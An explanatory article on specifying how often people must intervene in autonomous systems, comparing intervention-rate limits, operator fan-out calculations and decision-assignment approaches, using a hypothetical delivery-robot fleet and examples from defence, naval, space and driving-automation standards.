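# Specifying the frequency of human intervention as a requirement for autonomous systems

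## What counts as an intervention, and what counts as a requirement

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works out for itself how to achieve a goal people give it. Examples include self-driving cars, undersea survey vehicles and warehouse robots. The term has no generally agreed definition, but *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) lists three features on which there is some consensus: the system makes its own decisions, it operates in complex and unpredictable surroundings, and people intervene only to a limited extent.

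A buyer or a regulator may want to specify how often people intervene in an autonomous system. A company that buys robots wants to know how many staff it will have to pay to look after them, while a city that licenses the robots may care more that somebody checks on them. Either can set a requirement, a written statement of what must happen, and testers can then check whether the system and the people who run it meet it. Before writing the requirement, they have to decide what counts as an intervention.

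A hypothetical company runs 40 delivery robots on the pavements of one city district. Each robot works ten hours a day and makes two deliveries an hour, for a fleet total of 400 robot-hours and 800 deliveries a day. The average delivery run is one kilometre. The robots drive themselves, but when one is blocked, by a skip or a crowd for example, it stops and calls a remote operator, who can see its camera pictures and either send it instructions or steer it. The two operators on shift get 80 calls a day, one for every five robot-hours, and spend an average of three minutes on each. Sixty calls end with an instruction, 16 with the operator steering, and four with somebody going out in a van. Operators also step in eight times a day without a call, because something on the screen worries them.

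So how many interventions a day does this company have? Four, 16, 80 and 88 are all defensible answers.

### Kinds of intervention

In the broad sense, an intervention is any act by which a person changes, approves, corrects, stops or takes over what the system is doing during a task. Most interventions on a delivery robot fall into six kinds.

| Kind | What the person does | At the robot fleet |
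|---|---|---|
| Approve | Permits or refuses a step that the system proposes | Lets a robot cross where the pedestrian light is out |
| Advise | Supplies information or a new goal; the system keeps control of its own motion | Marks a path around the skip |
| Correct | Changes a setting or plan for the rest of the task | Lowers the top speed on a crowded street |
| Take over | Controls the motion directly | Backs a robot off a kerb |
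| Stop | Halts the system | Halts a robot that is heading for wet concrete |
| Repair | Fixes or frees the machine on the spot | Clears a jammed wheel |

The engineering body SAE International distinguishes advising a vehicle from taking over its driving in J3016, its standard for driving automation, although in both cases a person at a desk gets a robot moving again. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) explains the distinction. In remote assistance, a distant person supplies information so that a trip can continue, while the vehicle does all the driving; the person has no real-time deadline. In remote driving, the person performs some or all of the driving task as it happens. On the standard's scale of 0 to 5, a level 4 vehicle that needs only advice stays at level 4, but one that needs a remote driver drops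 to level 1 or 2 for that stretch. Telling a vehicle that the object ahead is only a plastic bag sounds like advice, but recognising objects is part of the driving task under the standard, so Bogdoll and colleagues had to decide for themselves how to classify it and chose assistance.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines intervention more narrowly, as a temporary change that ends after a set time or event, when the system resumes its task. This excludes emergency stops, which shut the process down and force a restart, and reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. Herrmann also ranks interventions by how much planning they demand of the user. From least to most, these are pausing the system and letting it resume, taking over, temporarily changing a threshold, and making changes whose side effects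 spread across several processes at once. The ranking is based on a theory of how people plan their actions, not on measurements of users' effort. For counting emergency stops, the broad sense of intervention seems better, because the operator still loses time and the customer still loses their dinner. Reconfiguration does not belong in the count, because an engineer who redraws the fleet's map overnight so that no robot meets the skip again has not intervened in a delivery.

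Interventions can also be sorted by who starts them. The 80 calls are requested interventions, and the operators started the other eight themselves. Unrequested interventions depend on the operator as well as on the machine. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes 16 search-and-rescue missions with teams of robots, in which operators stepped in to send robots down a chosen path, to get them over difficult ground, or to look for objects they thought the robots would miss. One operator thought most of the robots were doing well alone but still helped where possible. If a requirement counts such interventions, a robot can score worse because its operator is eager to help. Leaving them out is worse, because a robot that never calls for help would then get a perfect score even if it kept driving into trouble.

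Interventions also differ in what would have happened without them. A robot behind a crowd would mostly have waited until the crowd moved, and been delayed. A robot behind a skip would have failed its delivery. A robot rolling off the kerb into traffic might have hurt somebody. Sometimes the robot would have done better without help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a simulator study of remote operators, human help improved results in three scenarios, but the robot did better on its own in the fourth. Experts tended to hold back and give the robot time to recover, which made the work more efficient. Some of any fleet's interventions are therefore unnecessary, and you can't tell from the log which ones.

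Published figures seldom reflect these distinctions. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reported on a Korean delivery service with more than 20 robots in Seoul. The headline gives the figure as a share of journeys, but the article gives it as a share of distance. The robots travel more than 7,000 kilometres autonomously a month, so the remaining 0.8 per cent is roughly 56 kilometres. That could be 56 occasions on which a person helped for a kilometre, or 5,600 of ten metres each. The two measures can differ widely. If the operators of the invented fleet steer for 50 metres on each of their 16 takeovers, the robots cover 99.9 per cent of their distance autonomously but complete only about 90 per cent of their deliveries without a call.

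Some human help is never logged. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent over 120 hours in two districts of Seoul, walking alongside delivery robots and interviewing the people around them. Field operators in casual clothes and face masks followed the robots, adjusting routes, controlling speed and fixing faults from a phone or a controller. They hid in nearby buildings when customers came to collect their orders. In the morning, the same workers manually drove the robots to their waiting places. Shop staff loaded the food and split orders that were too big for one robot. A count of remote requests would have missed all of this work. People can disagree about whether loading a robot is an intervention or just part of the job, but steering it to its starting point surely is an intervention.

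### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials more often describe the human role in other terms. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person must approve or reject. With a human on the loop, a person monitors and steps in only when necessary. With a human out of the loop, the system works without oversight or intervention. The glossary uses "in the loop" slightly more loosely than the main text, since it includes the pilot of a remotely piloted vehicle, who controls the vehicle directly rather than approving its recommendations.

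One system may move between all three arrangements. The guidebook describes a ground vehicle that drives unsupervised on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, signals a control room, and returns to full autonomy once a remote operator has taken it through. Similarly, the human is out of the loop when one of the invented delivery robots travels a quiet street with nobody at the screen, on the loop while an operator watches, and in the loop when the robot waits for permission to cross a road. The Department of Defense tells testers to cover changes between arrangements and the case where the system relies on a person to step in and nobody does.

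"In the loop" specifies how often a person intervenes, because the person acts every time the decision comes up. "On the loop"terminology leaves the frequency open, since it covers both an operator who steps in once a minute and one who steps in once a year.

### What makes a requirement testable

A requirement states what a particular system needs to do, and a measure is the quantity testers use to judge whether it does it. This distinction comes from *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021), a report for the STAT Center of Excellence, which helps the US military design tests.

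Middleton gives eight criteria for a good requirement. It should be specific (covering one capability and giving a definite basis for accepting or rejecting the system), verifiable, clear and concise, accurate (with tolerances and units), feasible, necessary, consistent with the other requirements, and explicit about the conditions under which it applies. The worked example is an army vehicle that must hold its place in a formation "for 95% of maneuver operations". This fails most of the criteria, despite the exact percentage, because it doesn't define the right place or what counts as holding it. The rewritten version requires the vehicle to stay 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 metres from it along the line of travel, and to start moving within ten seconds of when that vehicle does.

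Now try the sentence "The robots shall need little human supervision." No test result could contradict it, since "little" has no number, so it is neither verifiable nor accurate. "Supervision" could mean watching a screen or answering calls, so two readers will count different things. It mentions no conditions. Nobody can tell whether it is feasible without knowing how much it asks. It is probably necessary, which is about all that it has going for it. A testable version has to fill in five blanks:

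- the kind of intervention that counts
- the exposure, which is the amount of operation over which to count, such as hours, kilometres or deliveries
- the conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, which engineers call the operational design domain
- the operator time that an intervention may take
- the level of confidence that the test must reach

A requirement for the invented fleet might read as follows. On the mapped pavements of the district, between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m. and without snow or ice, robots that cannot continue shall call for remote help no more than once per four robot-hours. The average call shall take no more than four minutes of an operator's time, and the test shall establish both figures with 95 per cent confidence. At one call per five robot-hours and three minutes a call, the fleet is somewhat below both limits.

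People tend to forget the confidence level. Suppose testers run the robots for 40 robot-hours and pass them if they call for help ten times or fewer. A fleet that averages 12 calls in 40 hours breaks the limit, but if its calls come independently of one another, it will still pass about one such test in three by luck. This problem is much worse for rare events than for calls that come every few hours. Leahy and colleagues give a sample safety requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving, in daylight on major highways. It states the event, the exposure and the conditions. But collecting enough real-world data to check it would mean running unverified vehicles for a very long time, so engineers have to break it down into requirements on sensors, control systems and other parts.

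A good requirement can still have a poor measure. Middleton rejects the percentage of mission time that the army vehicle spends in position, because that figure doesn't show how far out of position the vehicle was, or why. Middleton prefers a continuous record of the distances and of any safety warnings. A count of calls has the same problem, because it doesn't show whether the day's 80 calls came from 80 different problems or all from one skip. A log of the time, place and reason for each call would show this.

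Engineers can also specify too much. The Department of Defense describes systems engineers who try to write down, move by move, how a robot arm should avoid objects while it picks up a tool. They end up with conflicting rules that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool. The delivery fleet's requirements could conflict in the same way if they strictly limited calls but also required a robot to call whenever it is unsure.

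### Ceilings and floors

The sample requirement for the fleet sets a maximum on how much help the system may need. A requirement can also set a minimum on how often people must check or approve what the system does. The approval rule that defines a human in the loop is the strictest minimum, because a person must decide every time.

A ceiling applies to the robots, and engineers meet it by improving them. A floor applies to the company and its staff, who must meet it however good the robots are. Suppose the city requires an operator to approve every crossing of a main road, and one delivery in four includes one such crossing. That adds 200 approvals a day to the 80 calls. If the ceiling of 100 calls a day were carelessly drafted as a limit on all interventions, the company could not obey both rules, because the required approvals would put it over the limit. The sample requirement specifies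 "robots that cannot continue" to keep the two counts separate.

Engineers and regulators are divided among three main views on what form a requirement on human intervention should take. The first is that it should set a maximum number of interventions of a given kind that the system may need in a given amount of operation. The second is that it should assign each decision to the system or to a person and state the conditions under which that assignment holds. The third is that it should guarantee that people can intervene effectively whenever they choose to, however often they do.

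## The case for stating a number

A maximum number of interventions is the easiest of these requirements to test. Testers run the system, count how often people had to help, and compare the count with the limit. The number also helps buyers budget for staff. A buyer can estimate roughly how many operators to hire from a promise of at most one three-minute call per robot per hour, but not from a promise of "a high level of autonomy".

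The US military sought numbers for much the same reason. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) reports that its users of unmanned vehicles had struggled for years to find a common way to write their requirements.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, sponsored a working group on the problem from 2003. Military laboratories, users and contractors took part. Huang and colleagues set out the group's answer, which places an unmanned system on three axes:

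- **Human independence** is how far the system can do its job without people.
- **Mission complexity** covers things like time limits, the number of subtasks, and how much the system has to coordinate with others.
- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, moving obstacles, radio interference and so on.

They use a washing machine to explain why three axes are needed. It runs a wash without human help, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because the task is simple and conditions inside the drum are largely predictable.

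The group proposed five main metrics for human independence. The first is the share of mission time that operators spend interacting with the system, and the second is the share of the mission plan that people prepared beforehand. Only these two are plain percentages. The third is the level at which people give orders, from assigning a whole mission down to moving individual motors. The fourth is how well the system communicates; at the top of the scale, it works out whom to contact and negotiates with them. The fifth is the operator's workload. The group admitted that workload ratings can be highly subjective, and wondered whether to count mouse clicks or measure the time an operator can spend looking away from the screen.

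A draft scale from 0 to 10 divides the first metric into bands. People interact with the system for 66 to 95 per cent of the time at level 1, 36 to 65 per cent at level 4, 6 to 35 per cent at level 7, and almost none at level 10. These bands distinguish a remotely driven vehicle from one that mostly drives itself, but they are too coarse for deciding how many staff to hire. The delivery robots in the invented fleet each take up three minutes of an operator's time every five hours, or 1 per cent. If they called for help every hour, they would take up 5 per cent. Both figures fall between levels 7 and 10, although the second fleet needs five times as much of its operators' time, so a company is better off stating the percentage than the level.

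The group also did not recommend combining the three axes into one score. Huang and colleagues thought that a weighted average would probably oversimplify, and they left open whether systems scoring 5, 5 and 5 or 2, 5 and 8 are comparable just because both add up to 15. Much of the framework was also unfinished, including several of the scales for environmental complexity. According to a later NIST presentation, the work moved to an SAE committee in January 2008. The framework's most useful lesson for anyone writing a number is that a figure for human independence means little unless the mission and the environment are stated with it.

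### From minutes of help to numbers of staff

Suppose the delivery company now wants to open in the old town with 24 robots. The pavements are narrow and the market stalls move about. In a trial there, a robot works for 57 minutes on average before it needs help, and an operator then takes three minutes to get it going again. How many robots can one operator look after?

Two quantities determine the answer. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time (NT) as the expected time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time (IT) is the expected time a person must then spend on it to restore its performance. In the old town, NT is 57 minutes and IT is three minutes, so each robot has a 60-minute cycle and needs one intervention per operating hour.

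While the first robot works alone for 57 minutes, the operator has time to help 19 others for three minutes each. Adding the first robot back gives 20:

robots per operator = NT / IT + 1 = 57 / 3 + 1 = 20

Engineers call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from robot attention demand, the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up. They get this fraction by dividing interaction time by the length of the whole cycle. Here it is 3/60, or 5 per cent, so twenty robots take up all of one person's time. Robot attention demand is essentially the NIST group's first metric, so a buyer who knows the share of time that operators spend on a robot can estimate staffing by dividing one by that share.

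No operator can work constantly through a ten-hour shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that several studies found people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If the company plans for 60 per cent to leave some margin, one operator can handle 12 robots, and the old town needs two operators on shift. If an operator costs £24 an hour and each robot makes two deliveries an hour, remote help adds £1 to the cost of a delivery.

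| Help needed by each robot | NT (minutes) | IT (minutes) | Limit from the formula | Robots at 60% busy | Operator cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes every hour | 57 | 3 | 20 | 12 | £1.00 |
| 3 minutes every 2 hours | 117 | 3 | 40 | 24 | £0.50 |
| 3 minutes every 5 hours | 297 | 3 | 100 | 60 | £0.20 |
| 6 minutes every hour | 54 | 6 | 10 | 6 | £2.00 |

A number appeals to buyers because it lets them work out what an improvement is worth. Halving the rate of calls saves one operator in the old town, or £240 a day, so the company knows what to pay for software that would do it. The rate alone isn't enough, though, as the last row shows. If robots call once an hour, doubling the length of each call from three minutes to six doubles the staff they need.

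A company could also meet the number in ways that defeat its purpose. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next place where it gets stuck. An engineer could also build a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts only instructions written in formal logic, and writing them would use up the time saved. Crandall and colleagues add that neglect time depends on the chosen performance threshold, because a robot held to a higher standard needs help sooner. A rate of intervention therefore has to come with a statement of how much work the robots must do.

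### Why 20 robots are too many

The formula gives an upper limit and assumes that the robots are identical and independent, and that their calls come one after another. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can work alone long enough for the operator to deal with the rest. In a team of 12, one faulty robot that needs help every ten minutes would fail this check, because the other 11 could occupy the operator for 33 minutes.

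Real calls also bunch together. If the old-town calls come at random and vary in length around the three-minute average, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait for help of about nine minutes with 20 robots per operator and about three minutes with 12.

Cummings and Mitchell put waiting into the formula by adding the average waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

robots per operator = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

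In a test of the idea, 12 people, most of them military officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each used one of four versions of the software. The plainest showed the schedule as a table, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13.

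Drones waited mostly because the operator hadn't noticed that anything was wrong, which accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. They also sometimes waited because the operator was dealing with another drone. Including the waits cut the estimated number of drones per operator by 36 per cent with the most automated software and by up to 67 per cent with other versions. One version recommended changes to the schedule, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting seems more believable, since it held in both sessions.

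If the same cuts applied in the old town, the limit of 20 would fall to between 7 and 13, so 12 looks a bit optimistic. The earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review also suggest this, since single operators controlled up to 12 aircraft but only up to eight ground vehicles. However, a delivery robot calls when it is stuck, so the operator doesn't have to spot the problem, though this only helps when the robot detects that it is stuck.

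The correction may also overstate the effect of queues. With a three-minute wait, it gives the old town 57/6 + 1, or 10.5 robots per operator. But while one robot queues, the operator is helping another, and the formula has already counted those minutes as interaction time. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, finds that the maximum team size is always equal to or higher than the fan-out. The old-town figures show how this could happen. With 20 robots and random calls, the operator is busy only 87 per cent of the time, because there are quiet spells as well as queues. A twenty-first robot would still add some deliveries, but the other 20 would wait longer. The right limit therefore depends on whether the company cares more about making more deliveries or keeping the food hot.

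The inputs are probably a bigger problem than the formula. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left robots alone. Video recordings showed that users redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it a short journey because they didn't trust it with a long one. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring the time from one command until the robot either stopped making progress or received another command, which fitted the data better.

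Interaction time is also hard to estimate. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. Choosing and remembering take longer as the team grows, so a trial with one robot will underestimate the time needed with 12. If the old-town average rose from three minutes to four, an operator who was busy 60 per cent of the time could handle only nine robots.

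The formula also has no term for the time operators spend watching. In the original fleet, each robot calls once every five hours, so by the formula one operator could look after 60 robots, yet the company has two operators for 40. They spend only a fifth of their shift on calls and much of the rest watching the screens, so they also step in eight times a day without a call. Researchers are still revising the formula. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) present a model in *Fan-Out Revisited* that they report is more accurate than earlier ones. Goodrich, who helped devise the original formula, is a co-author.

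### The old-town requirement

The company can now write a fuller requirement than the one for its first district. On the mapped pavements of the old town, between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m. and without snow or ice:

1. Robots that cannot continue shall call for remote help no more than once per operating hour on average.
2. The average call shall take no more than three minutes of an operator's time, including the time to understand the situation.
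3. A robot shall wait no more than four minutes on average for an operator.
4. No operator shall look after more than 12 robots at once.
5. Robots shall need a visit in person no more than once per 100 operating hours.
6. The fleet shall complete at least two deliveries per robot-hour.
7. The test shall establish these averages with 95 per cent confidence, using operators who each have 12 robots to look after.

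The first two clauses fix the workload, and the limit of 12 robots follows from them. The sixth clause stops the supplier from meeting the first by slowing the robots down. The seventh requires testers to measure interaction time under realistic conditions because of what Olsen and Wood found. The robots in the trial averaged exactly one call an hour, so they would have to improve somewhat to pass at the required confidence level.

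The requirement counts only robots' calls for help, so a buyer would also want to limit collisions and how often an operator has to step in unasked.

### Ships and spacecraft

Governments have written requirements of this kind for much larger machines. In the defence act for 2021, the US Congress required the Navy to run engine machinery for 720 hours, or 30 days, before its Large Unmanned Surface Vessel could enter formal development. The test was meant to show that the machinery could run for long periods at sea with nobody aboard to look after it. The U.S. Navy (2023) announced that a diesel generator had passed what it called a "no touch" test, and the U.S. Navy (2024) announced that the last of the engine systems had passed. Inside Defense's *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems* reports that six systems passed in all, and that passing made an engine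 eligible for use in the future ships.

The requirement is clear because it permits no interventions in 720 hours, and an engine either meets it or doesn't. Unlike a limit of one accident per million hours, it is also short enough to test in full. But a single pass is weak evidence of a low failure rate, since an engine that breaks down every 720 hours on average has a better than one in three chance of surviving one run. The requirement should also specify what happens after a failed run. Inside Defense reports that the sixth test ran from 19 June to 5 September. That is 78 days, so the test must have included something besides a single 30-day run, such as preparation, pauses or fresh starts.

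Another limitation is that the tests took place on land, where an engine doesn't roll or take in salt air. By January 2026, the company Blue Water had run its propulsion system for more than 1,000 hours at sea, according to Marine Link's *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026), which describes 720 hours on land as the Navy's "original" requirement. The Navy's planned ocean crossings would require ships to operate without a crew for months at a time.

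Running an engine on a test stand does not show that a ship can navigate on its own. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) distinguishes automation from autonomy. It defines an automated process as one that runs without human control between a defined start and finish, though it still needs periodic maintenance, and an autonomous system as one that makes decisions and adapts to changes in its surroundings. A ship could go 30 days without a mechanic and still radio for advice every ten minutes, while another could navigate perfectly until a fuel filter clogged. Advice and repairs come from different people at very different costs, and a mechanic may be unavailable in mid-ocean. The old-town requirement therefore limits in-person visits separately from remote calls.

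Spacecraft designers have to worry about decisions even more, because contact with Earth can fail. They could state the requirement as a time, like the Navy's 720 hours, for example that a spacecraft must survive three days without hearing from the ground. NASA's rule for crewed spacecraft, *HR-39*, instead requires the spacecraft to be capable of autonomously running every function whose loss would be catastrophic. "Autonomously" here means without communication with mission control or real-time support from it. The rationale also covers a crew that is absent or incapacitated, in which case the spacecraft must be able to "safe itself", which means entering a condition that keeps the crew alive.

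For a short list of functions, the rule sets the number of interventions that the spacecraft may depend on at zero for as long as the emergency lasts. It doesn't specify hours or a rate, and people may intervene in everything else as often as they like. Zero makes more sense than an average when one missed intervention could kill the crew, but an average is fine for less serious failures, such as a delivery robot getting stuck behind a skip.

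### Scoring autonomy instead

Some researchers would rather measure autonomy itself than count interventions. In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) object that a developer can lower the rate at which people take over a self-driving car by testing it on easy routes, at quiet hours and in good weather. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They also argue that the NIST framework's metrics don't support mathematical analysis.

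Their own method starts by listing the capabilities that a task requires, such as steering, detecting objects and planning a path. For each capability, reliability is the permitted variance of the error divided by the actual variance, and responsiveness is the permitted response time divided by the actual response time. Either ratio is zero if the system misses the requirement. A level from 0 to 4 shows whether the system meets the requirements everywhere or only in some places. A separate degree of autonomy combines the ratios so that one excellent capability can't make up for several mediocre ones. In their worked example, car A has a degree of 27.5 on motorways but isn't reliable enough for towns. Car B has a degree of only 23.5 on motorways and 19.2 in towns, but gets the top level because it meets the requirements in both.

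Gyagenda and Roth's reliability score measures how well a machine performs, which is worth knowing, but an employer can't use it to staff a control room. They put all externally controlled or supervised operation at level 0, so a robot that calls for help once an hour gets the same level as one that calls once a year. The score is also subject to Goodhart's law, because the manufacturer may be the one who sets the permitted error. If a car keeps to its lane within 4 per cent of the lane's width, loosening the permitted error from 4 to 20 per cent multiplies its score by 25 without improving its driving.

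Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, addresses a different problem, how to judge a system from outside without knowing its design or goals. An observer would record the system's actions as a sequence, look up what a person would do, and compute the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. That number would then map to a level from 1 to 5. The proposal is conceptual, with no trial on a real machine. It also leaves out the operator, so a system that behaves exactly as a person would has a distance of zero and is placed at level 1, whether it is acting alone or someone is controlling it remotely.

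Pittman's survey of earlier measures includes one that comes much closer to an intervention rate. In 2021, Meakin proposed counting the changes in a system's surroundings, subtracting the number of times a supervisor interacted with it, and dividing the result by the number of changes. If an old-town robot meets 200 changes in an hour and calls a supervisor once, it has handled 99.5 per cent of them alone. Measuring exposure in changes rather than hours or kilometres gives a robot credit for working in a busy street. But it is hard to decide what counts as a change. The robot scores much better if every step a pedestrian takes is a change than if each passing pedestrian is only one. The measure also ignores how long each interaction lasts, so the company would still have to time its operators before it could decide how many to hire.

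## The case for stating who decides, and under which conditions

Call rates make little distinction between requests for help. Suppose five of the delivery fleet's 80 daily calls come from robots that have stopped at a crossing because the pedestrian light is out. An engineer could eliminate those calls by letting the robots cross without asking. The fleet would then make 75 calls a day, even further below its limit of 100, but the robots would be making a decision that the city probably wants a person to make.

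Many engineers and officials prefer to specify who takes each decision, because a count of interventions doesn't show which decisions a machine takes alone. One fleet of robots might call an operator once every five robot-hours about skips and cross main roads unaided, while another finds its own way round skips and calls just as often about main roads. Both would pass the same test. A system also scores better on a count when it fails to call, whether by design or because its sensors missed the problem. A limit on collisions would help, but a robot could cross at broken lights for months before a car hit it. If the requirement reserved that decision for an operator, the robot would breach it at the first unapproved crossing.

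### From levels to decisions

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, argued for this approach in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies that sorted machines into levels of autonomy, and it recommended that the department abandon such levels.

The task force thought that levels drew attention to the computer, when results depended on how well the computer and its operator worked together. Levels also implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, although a real vehicle can be at several levels at once. For instance, a delivery robot waiting for permission to cross a main road still tracks pedestrians and checks its battery by itself. The same objection applies to the NIST group's draft scale from 0 to 10, though that group did keep the mission and the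 environment on separate axes.

The Defense Science Board wanted designers to stop using levels and instead assign each mental task, such as planning a route or detecting a fault, explicitly to the computer or to a person. The assignment could change between phases of a mission and differ between the operator of one vehicle, the leader of a team and the commander of the whole mission. Designers were already making these choices, often without examining the burden on users. The board blamed poor choices for unsustainable spending on staff and training, and it linked friendly-fire deaths to new kinds of failure in more autonomous weapons.

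The advice persisted in later defence documents. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing at a defence industry conference, used the board's framework to introduce its subject. Ten years later, the Department of Defense included a similar instruction in its guidebook for testers. Under this guidance, people who write requirements should define which decisions are the system's responsibility and document the operating constraints they assume. They should also concentrate on what the system must do rather than how, because people often copy the human way of doing a job without noticing. For example, a robot with cameras on every side does not need a rule that it must turn to look both ways before crossing.

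The guidebook's list of good practice also recommends measurable goals "whenever possible". The Department of Defense evidently sees no conflict between stating who decides and setting numerical targets, at least in the requirements for a particular system.

### Goodhart's law in policies and contracts

The same guidebook is much more critical of numbers in policy. It recommends that policies specify outcomes, decisions and processes instead of particular metrics, both because technology can quickly make a metric obsolete and because of Goodhart's law. A threshold on computing power, for example, encourages developers to design for the threshold or stay just under it.

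The Department of Defense points to its own Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, as a better model. The directive's threshold is a kind of decision, selecting and engaging a target, rather than a metric such as how often a person steps in. Senior officials must review certain systems that cross that threshold. The department issued the directive in 2012 and needed only minor changes to it in 2023, despite a decade of rapid progress in AI.

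A review of this kind doesn't necessarily reserve the decision for a person. C4ISRNET (2016) quotes a later Defense Science Board study, which found that the directive does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons but subjects their development to much more rigorous review and approval. Officials therefore examine the weapon but don't necessarily approve each shot. The directive's long life is good evidence that its wording doesn't date quickly, but weaker evidence that the policy works, since a vague rule can also survive for years.

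This argument applies only partly to a contract for 40 delivery robots. Obsolescence hardly matters, because the contract covers one known machine and the buyer can renegotiate the number at renewal, whereas a weapons policy has to cover machines that nobody has designed yet and is slow to change. Goodhart's law still matters, because the supplier earns money by meeting the target. But suppliers can also get around rules about decisions. If operators must approve every crossing of a main road, the supplier could send the robots across busy streets that the city forgot to classify as main roads.

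### How the driving standard does it

SAE's J3016 is probably the best-known example of assigning roles without setting a frequency. It defines the driving task as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, excluding strategic choices (ANSI, 2018). Each level assigns this task and the fallback to the driver or to the system.

The latest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) has new short descriptions of the levels. At level 2, the system supports both steering and speed, while the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed. At level 3, the system drives under defined conditions, but a person has to take over after an alert or an obvious malfunction. At level 4, the system also drives under defined conditions, but nobody needs to take over to keep the risk down.

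Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in their fallback, which SAE International's 2021 edition illustrates with an example of each. In the level 3 example, a person takes over when something fails or the car leaves its permitted conditions. If that person doesn't respond, the car may do something cruder, such as stopping in its lane. In the level 4 example, the system brings itself to a "minimal risk condition" even after a complete loss of power.

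None of the level descriptions includes a rate of intervention, so a car that hands over every ten minutes and one that hands over once a year can both be level 3. The standard also defines a role by what the design expects of a person, whatever that person does, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. This helps a court decide after a crash who should have been watching the road, but it doesn't help predict whether anyone will be watching.

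J3016 still uses levels, but it avoids part of the Defense Science Board's criticism. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can move between levels during a trip. SAE describes the document as a set of definitions, and the 2026 edition adds that it is not a safety standard. A buyer who asks only for "level 4" has an incomplete requirement, because a shuttle that works only in a single car park on dry days could qualify. Pavement robots fall outside J3016, which covers motor vehicles on roads, but the delivery company can use the same method.

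### Finding the decisions

Developers have to identify the decisions a system involves before they can assign them. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) offer 17 questions to help with this. They worked closely with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, while developing a system in which several drones help emergency crews, for example by searching a river for a drowning person.

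The questions cover four topics: what information people and drones need to share, when people should give feedback or commands, when a drone should explain itself, and where drones make their own decisions. The last topic comes closest to a requirement. It includes which decisions a drone should make alone under normal conditions, how safety, ethics or regulations limit those decisions, and how somebody can raise or lower the drone's autonomy. Another question is whether a person has to make that change during the mission or a fixed rule can do it.

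Agrawal and colleagues express autonomy as a set of permissions. A drone that is allowed to start tracking a possible victim immediately has more autonomy than one that needs a person to confirm the sighting first. The operator could withdraw that permission in weather that the drone's vision software hadn't been trained for.

One of their examples is a drone whose battery runs low while it is tracking a victim. By default it flies home, but first it asks the other drones for a replacement. Working through the questions shows that the drones need to know one another's positions and have permission to choose a replacement among themselves. It also shows that a person may overrule their choice, and that the drone the person picks must then obey. The default can also depend on the circumstances. In discussions about sailors who fall overboard, the US Navy raised the case of a drone that has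 found somebody with no other help nearby. That drone should stay and, when its battery runs out, land in the water to serve as a beacon.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. The team tried the questions on a second type of mission, a building fire, but answered them from its own notes of earlier sessions with firefighters. This shows that the questions can be used to describe more than one type of mission. It is less clear whether a fire crew could answer them, or whether the questions would uncover decisions an ordinary interview would miss. None of the 17 questions is about how often anybody will have to intervene.

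### Turning roles into tests

"The operator decides" sounds harder to test than "no more than 100 calls a day". Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a way to make such statements testable for AI agents in banks. These are programs that carry out tasks by using other software, for instance to check a borrower's income or close a fraud alert. A bank would make a claim about each agent with four parts:

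- its autonomy tier, meaning how much it does alone and what happens when it cannot continue
- its operational design domain, which for a bank includes the use case, the data, the customers and the country
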